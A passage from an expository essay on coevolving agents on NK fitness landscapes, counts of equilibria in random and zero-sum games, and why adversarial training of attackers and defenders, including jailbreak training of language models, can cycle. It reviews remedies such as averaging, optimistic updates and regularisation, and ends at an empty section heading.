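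The assumption about L holds only on fairly rugged landscapes. In Kauffman and Weinberger's 96-trait walks, raising K roughly fourfold from 24 to 95 cut the number of steps by about two-thirds, but raising it fourfold from 2 to 8 cut the number by only a quarter. The argument also doesn't determine the constant of proportionality, which can be well above one. Kauffman and Johnsen simulated grids of 25 agents, with four neighbours for each interior agent and C set to 1. A constant of one would put the boundary at K = 4, yet no grid with K of 8 or less came fully to rest within 200 generations. The grids settled gradually at K = 10 and quickly at K = 14.

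On larger grids, part of the system could stop changing while the rest continued to change. In a grid of 100 greedy agents with K = 10 and C = 1, some regions stayed the same for dozens of generations while the agents around them changed, until the whole grid stopped changing. In many other greedy runs, one part stopped changing permanently while the other part cycled.

### A case with an exact answer

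The physicists Per Bak, Henrik Flyvbjerg and Benny Lautrup solved a version of the model mathematically in 1992. Peliti explains in *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* that their version has a very large number of agents on maximally rugged landscapes, and that each agent gets new partners at every step. In this version, C is the number of outside traits that affect the agent as a whole, and a change in any of them gives the agent a new random fitness.

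The solution keeps track of ρ_M(F, t), the share of agents at time t that have fitness F and for which M of the N possible changes would be harmful. It changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \rho_M}{\partial t}=-\Big(1-\frac{M}{N}\Big)\rho_M+B_{M,N}(F)\,\Phi(F,t)-\frac{C}{N}A(t)\,\rho_M+\frac{C}{N}A(t)\,B_{M,N}(F)$$

The two terms without C describe the agents' own improvements. Agents leave the group when they find a better configuration, and others join at rate Φ when an improvement brings them to fitness F. B is the probability that exactly M of N random neighbours are less fit than F. The two terms with C describe agents that leave or join the group because a partner's move has changed their fitness. A is the activity, the share of attempted changes that succeed, and it shows whether the system is still changing.

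When C is small, activity falls to zero and every agent rests at a local equilibrium. When C is large, activity levels off above zero and the agents never stop. The dividing value follows from asking whether one disturbance causes more than one further disturbance. A disturbed agent on a maximally rugged landscape makes about ln N changes before it reaches a peak. Each change disturbs C/N other agents on average. One disturbed agent therefore disturbs about C ln N / N others, and the chain reaction sustains itself when this number exceeds one. The critical coupling is

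$$C_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{N}{\ln N}$$

The critical coupling is about 22 for 100 traits and about 1,090 for 10,000 traits, so it falls from 22% of N to 11%.

The sharp transition depends on the large number of agents and the constant change of partners. Two agents with fixed tables may happen to reach a joint state that suits them both and stay there, but agents that keep getting new partners cannot rely on such a state. Peliti also warns that the formula depends strongly on the assumption of maximal ruggedness. The formula supports the general picture of one regime in which agents settle and another in which they keep changing, but it does not confirm that the boundary for a pair lies at K = C.

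### Larger agents

Most of the 1991 simulations used agents with 24 traits, and later work suggests that this number affects the results. Vidgen and Padget could not find a publicly available program for the coupled model, so they wrote one, which they describe in *Sendero* (2009). They report that its results match Kauffman's for both single and coupled agents.

*Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020), by the computer scientist Larry Bull, compares pairs with 20 traits and pairs with 100. Bull ran each setting 100 times for 5,000 generations, using ten random starts on each of ten sets of tables. With 20 traits, fitness fell significantly as coupling increased only when C was at least as large as K. With 100 traits, it fell at every K tested. The 2021 paper that contains the eight-entry table reports the same result after 20,000 generations, with C as high as 7.

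Bull's explanation is that small agents with high K have many peaks of similar height, so an opponent that pushes them from one peak to another does little harm. The K = C boundary may therefore result partly from small N. However, K went no higher than 10 in these comparisons, which is half of the traits for an agent with 20 but only a tenth for an agent with 100, so the boundary for larger agents may lie at a higher K. Bull also measured final fitness, not whether the pairs had stopped moving.

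*An NKCS Model of Bookchin's Communalism* (Bull, 2024) reports a similar result for three agents. It compares ordinary coevolution with a voting scheme, in which an agent may make a change only if at least one of the other two is no worse off. With 20 traits and C = 3, ordinary coevolution led to higher fitness once K exceeded 6, which is C times the number of other agents. With 100 traits and C above 1, the voting scheme led to higher fitness at every K tested, up to 8.

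### The edge of chaos

Kauffman and Johnsen also proposed that evolution would adjust K until a system lies at the boundary between settling and perpetual change, which they called the edge of chaos. On their 25-agent grids, average fitness was highest at K between 8 and 10, where the grids began to come to rest. When they gave two agents a different K from the others, those two did better if their K was closer to that range. But K never changed during these runs, and Kauffman and Johnsen urge caution. Newman and Palmer object that selection raises the fitness of individuals, not the average of the system. In the two-agent simulations, both agents did better with different values of K than when both had the value that maximised average fitness. A later model by Kauffman and Neumann did move towards the boundary, but it allowed successful agents to replace others. Bak and Kauffman found no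 such movement in unpublished simulations, apparently without replacement. Fossil evidence does not settle the matter, because Newman's *A model of mass extinction* reproduces the extinction pattern cited in support of such theories without any coevolution.

### Help as well as harm

The two agents in the coupled model need not be adversaries. In a version with growing and shrinking populations, Kauffman and Johnsen measured whether each species gained or lost from its neighbours. About 51% of the links were beneficial at K = 0, roughly what chance would give, compared with 66% at K = 4 and 52% at K = 16. Species that were each pursuing only their own fitness had ended up in arrangements that benefited both sides. Some of the settling in the model may therefore come from mutual benefit, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

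## Why opposed payoffs change the answer

Each agent in the coupled NK model has its own random tables, so a move that helps one agent may happen to help the other too. This is less likely in jailbreaking, where the attacker's gain is mostly the defender's loss. The game is not exactly zero-sum, because the defender must also stay useful to ordinary users, but exactly opposed payoffs are still the natural case to compare with independent ones. The comparison is simplest when K = N − 1 and C = N, because every contribution then depends on every trait of both agents, so a change in any trait gives both agents new random payoffs.

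### Counting local equilibria

The count for opposed payoffs is a new calculation rather than a published result. It relies only on the fact that independent random numbers are equally likely to fall in any order.

With independent payoffs, the expected number of local equilibria is, as before, the square of the expected number of peaks on a single landscape. At K = N − 1 that makes

$$\frac{4^N}{(N+1)^2}$$

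With 24 traits each, that is about 4.5 × 10¹¹, or one joint state in 625.

In a zero-sum game, a single number V describes each joint state. The attacker receives V and the defender receives −V. At a local equilibrium, V must be higher than the N values the attacker could switch to and lower than the N values the defender could switch to. These 2N + 1 numbers can fall in (2N + 1)! orders, and in N! × N! of them V lies exactly in the middle, with the attacker's alternatives below it and the defender's above. There are 4^N joint states, so the expected number of local equilibria is

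$$\frac{4^N\,(N!)^2}{(2N+1)!}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{N}}$$

When each member of the pair has 24 traits, the expected number of local equilibria is 0.18. The chance that a landscape has at least one cannot exceed this number, so at least 82% of these landscapes have none. A pair on a landscape with no local equilibrium can never stop changing, whichever of the three 1991 update rules it follows.

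| Traits per agent | Identical payoffs | Independent payoffs | Zero-sum payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 28 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 8,700 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 5.7 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.18 |
| 100 | 8.0 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁵⁶ | 0.09 |

In the first row, each agent has one trait, so the agents play an ordinary game with two choices per player. The formula gives 2/3, which agrees with a result Alan Goldman published in 1957. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) restates Goldman's result for any number of choices. The remaining third of these games work like matching pennies, compared with only one in eight when payoffs are independent.

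The gap widens so fast because a state that is good for one agent is bad for the other. Suppose a state's V is higher than a share u of all the values on the landscape. The state is a local equilibrium with probability u^N(1 − u)^N. A high V suits the attacker but almost guarantees that the defender can improve, and a low V does the reverse. The probability peaks at u = ½, where it is 4^(−N), the reciprocal of the number of joint states. Both agents can have high payoffs at once when their payoffs are independent, but in the zero-sum game the rare equilibria lie near the median, typically within about seven percentile points of it for 24 traits, so neither side ends up much better off than in a random joint state.

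### Nearly opposed payoffs and unequal sides

Exact opposition is a special case. More generally, the two payoffs in each joint state can follow normal distributions with a correlation between −1 (exact opposition) and 0 (independence). The following figures are numerical approximations for 24 traits on each side.

| Correlation | Expected local equilibria | Share of joint states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 billion | 1 in 625 |
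| −0.7 | about 1.3 billion | 1 in 220,000 |
| −0.9 | about 830,000 | 1 in 340 million |
| −0.99 | about 4 | 1 in 70 trillion |
| −1 | 0.18 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion |

Even a small departure from exact opposition brings back local equilibria. At a correlation of −0.9, the typical landscape has hundreds of thousands of them, but their share of all joint states is half a million times smaller than with independent payoffs. Adapting agents do not sample joint states at random, so these shares are only a rough guide to how long a pair would keep moving. Still, they suggest that strong opposition can delay settling enormously without ruling it out.

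The zero-sum result also depends on the two agents having equally many moves. If the attacker has 36 traits and the defender 12, the expected number of local equilibria rises from 0.18 to about 82, because the defender has few ways to undo the attacker's gains. At these equilibria, V is higher than at the attacker's 36 alternatives and lower than at the defender's 12, which puts it around the 74th percentile on average. An unequal contest may therefore settle, but at an equilibrium that favours the side with more moves.

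### Smoother landscapes

At intermediate K and C, opposed payoffs create a difficulty that the 1991 model does not have, because in a zero-sum game one set of contribution tables must serve both agents. Suppose each contribution depends on K + 1 of the attacker's traits and C of the defender's. C still controls how much the defender's moves disturb the attacker, but it now also controls how rugged the defender's own landscape is. With C = 1, no two defender traits interact, so the defender has a single peak for any given attacker. Likewise, K controls both how rugged the attacker's landscape is and how much the attacker's moves disturb the defender. The rule of thumb that pairs settle quickly when K exceeds C compares the ruggedness of an agent's landscape with the disturbance from its partner. An experimenter can adjust these separately in the 1991 model, but not in the zero-sum version.

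An exact count is still possible if each agent's traits are divided into equal blocks and each attacker block interacts only with the matching defender block. Each pair of blocks is then a small version of the fully random landscape, and the expected number for the whole system is the product of the expected numbers for the pairs. The results for 24 traits per agent are as follows.

| K | C | Independent payoffs | Zero-sum payoffs |
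|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 million | 0.005 |
| 7 | 8 | 530 million | 0.03 |
| 11 | 12 | 9.9 billion | 0.06 |
| 23 | 24 | 450 billion | 0.18 |

Local equilibria are more common on rugged landscapes in both columns, in line with the 1991 simulations, but with opposed payoffs the expected number never reaches one. Players on smooth landscapes are the least likely to stop changing entirely. At K = 0, the pair plays 24 separate games in which each player has two choices. On average, sixteen of these games settle and the other eight cycle, as in matching pennies.

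The answer is unknown in other arrangements. There appears to be no published simulation of coupled NK agents with opposed payoffs, so nobody has measured how long such pairs keep moving at different values of K and C, or whether they repeat a short loop or wander.

Biologists have come closest with models of hosts and parasites, whose interests do conflict. Peliti describes a minimal version with one gene per species and two forms of each gene. When the forms match, the parasite's fitness rises by a factor of 1 + s and the host's falls by a factor of 1 + r. Solé and Sardanyés (2013), in *Red Queen Coevolution on Fitness Landscapes*, simulate a similar pair spread over the surface of a sphere. Without parasites, the two types of host divide the surface into large, fairly stable patches. Adding parasites keeps the patches shifting, as long as both species survive. Solé and Sardanyés remark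 that coevolution typically has no single fitness landscape that all the species climb, so the usual argument that adaptation must end does not apply.

Models with several interacting genes give mixed results. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* (Fenton and Brockhurst, 2007) varies how the costs of resistance and virulence genes add up. Fluctuations were more likely when the cost accelerated with each additional gene than when it rose steadily or levelled off. *Effects of Epistasis on Infectivity Range During Host-Parasite Coevolution*, by contrast, finds that strong positive interactions between infectivity genes are likely to leave parasites stuck on a local peak if hosts change suddenly and chance events affect the parasites. Neither model uses NK tables, but both indicate that the form of the interactions matters as well as their number.

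### When any strategy is a possible move

The agents so far could change only one trait at a time. If each agent instead has D alternatives in every joint state, the expected number of local equilibria in the zero-sum game is 4^N(D!)²/(2D + 1)!, and every alternative added to both sides cuts it by a factor of about four. If an agent can switch to any configuration at all, the pair is playing a random two-player game with n = 2^N strategies each, and the formula becomes the one from 1957:

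$$\frac{(n!)^2}{(2n-1)!}$$

For agents with four traits, the expected number drops from 0.41 to about one in 19 million.

Game theorists have studied such random games in detail. A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy. Karelas and colleagues compile the average number of pure equilibria for several kinds of game and work out how many cycles arise when the players alternate best responses.

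| Payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria | With n = 2²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | n²/(2n − 1) | 8.4 million |
| Symmetric (the players could swap roles) | 2 − 1/n | 2 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-sum | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | below 10^(−10,000,000) |

When payoffs are identical, the players cannot cycle, because each move raises the score they share. They also settle fast. The formula that Karelas and colleagues derive for the number of best-response paths implies that the longest path in a game with 2²⁴ strategies per player has around ten moves.

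Independent and zero-sum games both have about ½ ln n cycles on average, or about eight for n = 2²⁴ strategies, counting each pure equilibrium as the shortest kind of cycle. The longest cycle is on the order of √n moves, or a few thousand. Cycles longer than an equilibrium are about equally common in both kinds of game. Opposed payoffs therefore remove the equilibria from a large random game without adding cycles, so every path ends in one of the longer cycles.

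### Best responses, better responses and turn order

Even when an equilibrium exists, players who alternate best responses usually miss it. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020) prove this for large games with independent payoffs in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*. If each player has n strategies, each new best response has a 1/n chance of reaching an equilibrium. But each strategy has only one best response, so once a player returns to an earlier strategy, play repeats forever. As in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely after about √n moves, far fewer than the roughly n needed to find an equilibrium. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, put the probability of reaching an equilibrium at about √(π/n), which is one in 2,300 when each player has 2²⁴ strategies.

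Players who pick at random among all their improvements do far better. Amiet and colleagues show that in large games these players almost always reach a pure equilibrium if one exists, and about 63% of games have one. They can get stuck elsewhere only in a set of joint states that no available improvement leads out of, and large games with an equilibrium hardly ever have such a set. The greedy rule of the 1991 simulations differs from the random and fitter rules in the same way. Picking at random helps little in a large zero-sum game, because such a game almost never has a pure equilibrium.

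Single-trait moves resemble a game in which every trait is a separate player with two strategies. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019), Karelas and colleagues report that when such games have many players, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability if ties between payoffs are rare. The resemblance is loose because each player in those games has its own payoff, while all the traits of an NK agent share one.

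With two players, strict alternation and random turn order give the same chance of success. A player who has just made a best response has nothing to improve until the opponent moves, so a second turn in a row changes nothing. With three or more players, turn order matters a great deal. Heinrich and colleagues show that in large games a fixed rotation almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, while a random order almost always does if one exists. In their example with three players and two actions each, the players cycle through four joint states forever under a fixed rotation, but under a random order they eventually leave this cycle and settle. The order of updates could therefore matter when training whole populations of attackers and defenders, even if it doesn't for a single pair.

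*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games in which all players are in effect trying to raise the same score. Two players who take turns always settle in such a game. If they move at the same time and have many actions, they almost always end up switching back and forth between two joint states, because each responds to the action the other has just abandoned. With 95% probability, this starts within about ten steps. If one of them had waited a turn, they would have reached an equilibrium. In simulations with three or more players, the problem disappeared as the number of actions grew. Updating an attacker and a defender concurrently carries some risk of the same mismatch, though small training steps are much smaller changes than a jump to a best response.

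### Partly aligned payoffs

Real attackers and defenders fall somewhere between exact opposition and independence, and may even agree about some outcomes. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, start from independent payoffs and make the two players' payoffs identical in a random share p of the joint states. The expected number of pure equilibria becomes

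$$p\,\frac{n^2}{2n-1}+(1-p)$$

With 2²⁴ strategies each, making the two players' payoffs identical in 1% of states raises the expected number of pure equilibria from one to about 84,000. Mimun and colleagues prove that for any fixed share p above zero, alternating best responses almost certainly reach a pure equilibrium once the game is large enough. Roughly, this is because each best response has probability p of landing on a state where the payoffs are identical. The payoff there is the highest available to the player who moved, so it has about an even chance of being the highest available to the other player too. The players should therefore settle after about 2/p moves, or 200 when p is 1%, while a loop takes thousands of moves to form.

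The same reasoning suggests that play would settle in a game that is zero-sum except in scattered states where the players' interests align, although Mimun and colleagues did not study that case. But the players' best responses must lead to some of those states. If an attacker and a defender both lose when the defender produces gibberish, they share an interest in avoiding it, but neither would choose that outcome as a best response, so play would not settle there.

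The result changes if the two sides' payoffs tend to conflict in every joint state. Mimun and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Rinott and Scarsini that, as the number of strategies grows, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the two payoffs in each state are negatively correlated, however weakly, and grows without limit if they are positively correlated. The hundreds of thousands of local equilibria at a correlation of −0.9 are consistent with this theorem because each had to beat only 24 alternatives on each side, not millions.

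In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) show that with just ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no best-response cycle. To test whether cycles also predict how more realistic learners behave, they generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning rules on each from 100 starting points. The rules included reinforcement learning, in which players repeat moves that have worked well, and a rule in which players try to anticipate the opponent's next move. The share of moves that belonged to cycles explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. Some runs failed to converge in games without cycles, and others converged in games that had only cycles. Still, the result suggests that failure to converge is not limited to players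 who switch straight to their best response.

These results leave a gap between them, and Karelas and colleagues list as an open question how the number and length of cycles depend on the correlation between the payoffs, which ranges from −1 to 1.

### Mixed strategies

These counts leave out mixed strategies. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so even a zero-sum landscape without any local equilibrium has a mixed one. This matters somewhat in practice, because a language model that samples its prompts at random can mix attacks, while an NK agent has only one configuration at a time.

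A mixed equilibrium can exist without step-by-step adaptation reaching it. An agent that holds one configuration at a time can match the equilibrium only through the share of time it spends on each strategy, and the lopsided version of matching pennies shows that these shares can settle on the wrong values. An agent that responds only to the opponent's latest move also has no reason to keep the right proportions, because all the strategies in the mix give the same expected payoff at equilibrium. If it drifts slightly, it has no incentive to correct itself until the opponent starts to exploit the drift. A defender would also have to mix over whole sets of parameters, for example by keeping many trained versions in use, but ordinary training discards the old version at every step.

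Outside zero-sum games, there may also be too many equilibria to aim for. Galla's *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games* analyses large random games in which strategies spread within two populations according to how well they do. Under some conditions, the populations settle on a single Nash equilibrium, but under others there are exponentially many equilibria and the populations' behaviour does not resemble them. Zero-sum games have no such transition.

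Whether learners find a mixed equilibrium depends on the learning rule. In simulations by Pangallo and colleagues, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's entire record, often converged to a mixed equilibrium. But alternating best responses can settle only on a pure equilibrium.

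## When adversarial training cycles on a smooth landscape

The local equilibria counted so far were on landscapes with random payoffs. Adversarial training can also go on forever when nothing is random and each side always faces a landscape without separate peaks. Balcan and colleagues proved this for a game simple enough to follow by hand.

### One weight that keeps changing sign

The defender is a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It multiplies each feature x_i of an example by a weight w_i, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Feature i averages μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker knows the weights and may shift every feature of every example by up to ε in either direction. The defender chooses its weights to minimise

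$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

δ is the attacker's shift. The first term is zero for examples well inside the correct side and grows steadily as they move towards the wrong side. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The attacker tries to maximise the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum.

Against any fixed attack, the defender's loss has exactly one minimum. The attacker's best reply is to shift each feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight.

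A feature is robust if its average is further than ε from zero, and non-robust otherwise. The attacker can push the average of a non-robust feature past zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class. Suppose ε is 0.3 and a feature has an average of 0.1 in class +1 (class −1 is the mirror image). A defender trained on clean data gives this feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the feature by −0.3, which moves its average to −0.2. A negative weight now works better, so the weight turns negative when the defender retrains. The attacker then reverses its shift, the average becomes +0.4, and the weight turns positive again.

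If this is the only feature, it always equals its average, and λ is 0.5, then the best weight is twice the shifted average.

| Round | Attacker's shift | Shifted average | Defender's new weight | Loss after retraining | Loss after the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

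A defender that gave the feature no weight would have a loss of 1.00 against every attack. Each retraining brings the defender's loss below 1.00, but the loss rises above 1.00 as soon as the attacker responds.

One weight that flips does not prove that the whole classifier fails to settle, because the defender might come to rely on robust features and let the other weights shrink. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data of the following kind. One robust feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. All the other features have positive averages below ε/2 and limited variance. Their simplified condition is

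$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lVert\mu'\rVert}+\frac{\lambda}{2\lVert\mu'\rVert^2}\right)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\sigma_{\max}$$

where σ_max, taken to be at least 1, is an upper limit on the features' standard deviations, and ‖μ′‖ is the length of the vector of non-robust averages, which grows as features are added. The condition holds when there are enough non-robust features and λ is large enough. The non-robust features are then so useful in combination that they keep at least a fixed share of the squared weight after every retraining. Since their weights cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next, and the total weight cannot shrink to zero, every round changes the classifier by at least a fixed amount. It therefore never converges.

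### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium that is good for the defender. At equilibrium in the example, the attacker shifts the feature by only −0.1, which makes the feature's average zero in both classes. The feature then carries no information, so the defender gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, with zero weight on every non-robust feature. But as long as the weight is not zero, the attacker's best reply is always the full shift of 0.3, which sends the defender's weight past zero. Even if the weight reached zero, all shifts would be equally good for the attacker, so it would have no reason to choose −0.1.

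The defender can reach the robust classifier by optimising against the worst case directly. The worst shift lowers an example's margin by ε|w_i| for each feature, so the attacker drops out of the formula:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The term ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the one-feature example, the loss before the penalty is 1 + 0.2w for a small positive weight w and 1 + 0.4|w| for a small negative one, so the minimum is at zero. Under alternation, the defender treats the shift of −0.3 as fixed, so a more negative weight seems to reduce the loss. Here the shift reverses when the weight crosses zero, so crossing does not reduce the loss.

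The two methods produced very different classifiers in experiments. In one experiment, about 2,000 non-robust features had averages of 0.01, ε was 0.02, and a single robust feature was correct 70% of the time. The alternating defender had 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct optimisation scored 70% on both. The alternating defender's weights also kept fluctuating over the 50 rounds. The theorem would have required λ to be above about 2, but λ was only 0.01, so cycling evidently also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

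The second experiment used handwritten zeros and ones. When the defender took five gradient steps per round, direct optimisation reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and alternation about 20%. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the alternating defender's accuracy by about ten percentage points, and a third brought the drop to almost twenty. The alternating defender did worse the more fully it adapted to the latest attack, as one would expect if overshooting is the problem.

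Direct optimisation needs a formula for the worst attack. Such a formula exists for linear classifiers but not for language models, so language model developers have to search for attacks, which leads to some form of alternation between training the attacker and training the defender.

### Circling under small steps

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but do not remove it. In the standard example, one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. For a fixed y, the first player's landscape is a straight slope with no peaks at all. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with learning rate η, the updates are

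$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

so the players spiral outward at any learning rate. Each step follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium, and a tangent always leads outside the circle. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that taking turns keeps the players at a bounded distance but brings them no closer.

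Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that players who favour whatever has worked best will circle if their steps are infinitely small. The proof uses two facts. If some equilibrium uses every action, a certain measure of the players' distance from it never changes. The motion also preserves volume, meaning that it never squeezes a group of starting points into a smaller region. Motion that preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep returning close to where it began. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Each player's regret, the average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, shrinks like 1/t even while the players circle, so a good long-run score is not evidence that a player has settled.

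Machine-learning researchers met this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, learns to produce images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the contest to one parameter per side. The real data are all zeros, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. While θ is off target, the slope gets steeper and pushes θ towards zero. The slope is steepest when θ reaches zero, so it pushes θ past zero to the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant.

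A penalty on the discriminator's slope acts like friction. Mescheder and colleagues proved that GANs with such a penalty converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium. Real training starts far away, where this guarantee does not apply. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that penalising the slope on either real or generated images is enough for their improved GAN to converge near its equilibrium. But when they trained it on images of 1,000 kinds with a penalty on the real images alone, it diverged early. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds.

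### Four remedies

The table shows how several rules perform in the xy game after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The players start at x = 1 and y = 0, a distance of 1 from the equilibrium.

| Rule | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | about 1 |
| Taking turns, average of all positions | 0.19 |
| Simultaneous steps with extrapolation | 0.61 |
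| Optimistic steps | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous steps with a penalty of strength 0.1 | 0.61 |

**Averaging** cancels the circling because positions on opposite sides of the equilibrium offset each other. In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies have low exploitability, even though the players keep moving. Averaging also requires play to stay within bounds. Gidel and colleagues show that in the outward spiral, the average diverges too. Averaging also fails to help when players respond only to the latest move. The linear classifier's weight alternates between −0.4 and 0.8, and the average, 0.2, is the weight it had after training on clean data.

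It is also unclear how to compute the average of policies represented by neural networks, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path*. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. The developer can avoid this problem by picking at random among saved versions, but must then store and serve them all.

**Optimistic updates** make each player respond to where the opponent is heading. In the extrapolation method, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply them from their original position. In the xy game, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at every step, so the spiral turns inward. The optimistic version avoids the extra gradient computation by using the latest gradient as a forecast of the next one. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020)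 describes it as a response to the divergence of ordinary gradient steps. In games like this one, with optimistic updates, the strategies stop changing and exploitability goes to zero.

**Regularisation towards a reference policy** changes the game. Each player's payoff becomes

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where r_i is the player's reward, π_i its current policy and π_i^ref a fixed policy, usually the model before this round of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model training often includes this term anyway, to keep the model from drifting, as *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) notes. The players that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study also have a penalty, but it stays the same size while their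 accumulated payoffs grow, so it does not stop the circling. A penalty inside the payoff applies afresh in every round and pulls the players inward.

The parameters can then settle, but at the equilibrium of the altered game rather than the original one. If a quadratic penalty of strength 0.1 pulls x towards 1 and y towards 0, the xy players settle near x = 0.01 and y = 0.10. A stronger penalty makes training more stable but can leave the players more exploitable in the original game. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that one can choose the strength to suit a planned number of rounds or reduce it gradually, and that reducing it gradually eventually removes the bias but slows convergence.

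**Training against past opponents** penalises a defender for forgetting an old defence. In the one-feature example, a defender that retrains on all past attacks together chooses weights of −0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the first three rounds. Later attacks push the weight off zero, but each new attack makes up a smaller part of the record, and after 100 rounds the weight stays within 0.01 of zero. The attacker never stops switching, shifting the feature by −0.3 about two-thirds of the time and by +0.3 the rest, so the shifted feature averages zero. The defender's parameters and the attacker's long-run frequencies converge, and the defender's exploitability becomes small.

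The general guarantee is weaker than the result in this example, because Robinson's theorem on fictitious play covers only averages in zero-sum games. The example does better because a single weight, zero, is safe against both attacks. The defender with room for one filter against ten disguises has no such option, and any single version of it remains open to nine of them, however long its memory. Training a population of attackers side by side can serve the same purpose as keeping a record of past ones, and has the same limitation.

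### What is proved about the final strategies

Developers usually deploy the last version of a model, so theorists increasingly study how fast the final round's strategies approach equilibrium. In zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the speed depends on what the players can observe.

| What each player observes | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the final strategies |
|---|---|---|
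| How each of its actions would have done | 1/t | 1/t |
| Only the payoff of the action it took | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/4) |
| That payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) |

The best known methods achieve these rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a rate of 1/t, halving exploitability takes only twice as many rounds.

Cai and colleagues reach the 1/t rate in the first row by having each player run an ordinary learning rule in the background but play the running average of the strategies it recommends. The final strategy is therefore also the average. Their bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. Optimism alone is less reliable, and they cite a proof that the final strategies of one popular optimistic rule can converge arbitrarily slowly.

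Fiegel and colleagues proved that the gap in the second row is unavoidable. Near a mixed equilibrium, the opponent's strategy makes a player's actions almost equally good, so the player learns very little from the payoffs about which one is better. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, closed the gap for players who also see what the opponent did. Even in this basic setting, the best attainable rate is not yet fully understood, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes.

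Jailbreak training resembles the third row, since the developer records both the prompts and the replies. But the proofs assume that a player can adjust the probability of each action separately and that payoffs are linear in those probabilities. A language model has too many possible prompts or replies to adjust each one separately. Training instead changes their probabilities together through shared parameters, and payoffs are not linear in those parameters. The theorems show that training can converge even when payoffs are opposed, but they don't guarantee that co-trained language models will converge.

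### The same motion from a different cause

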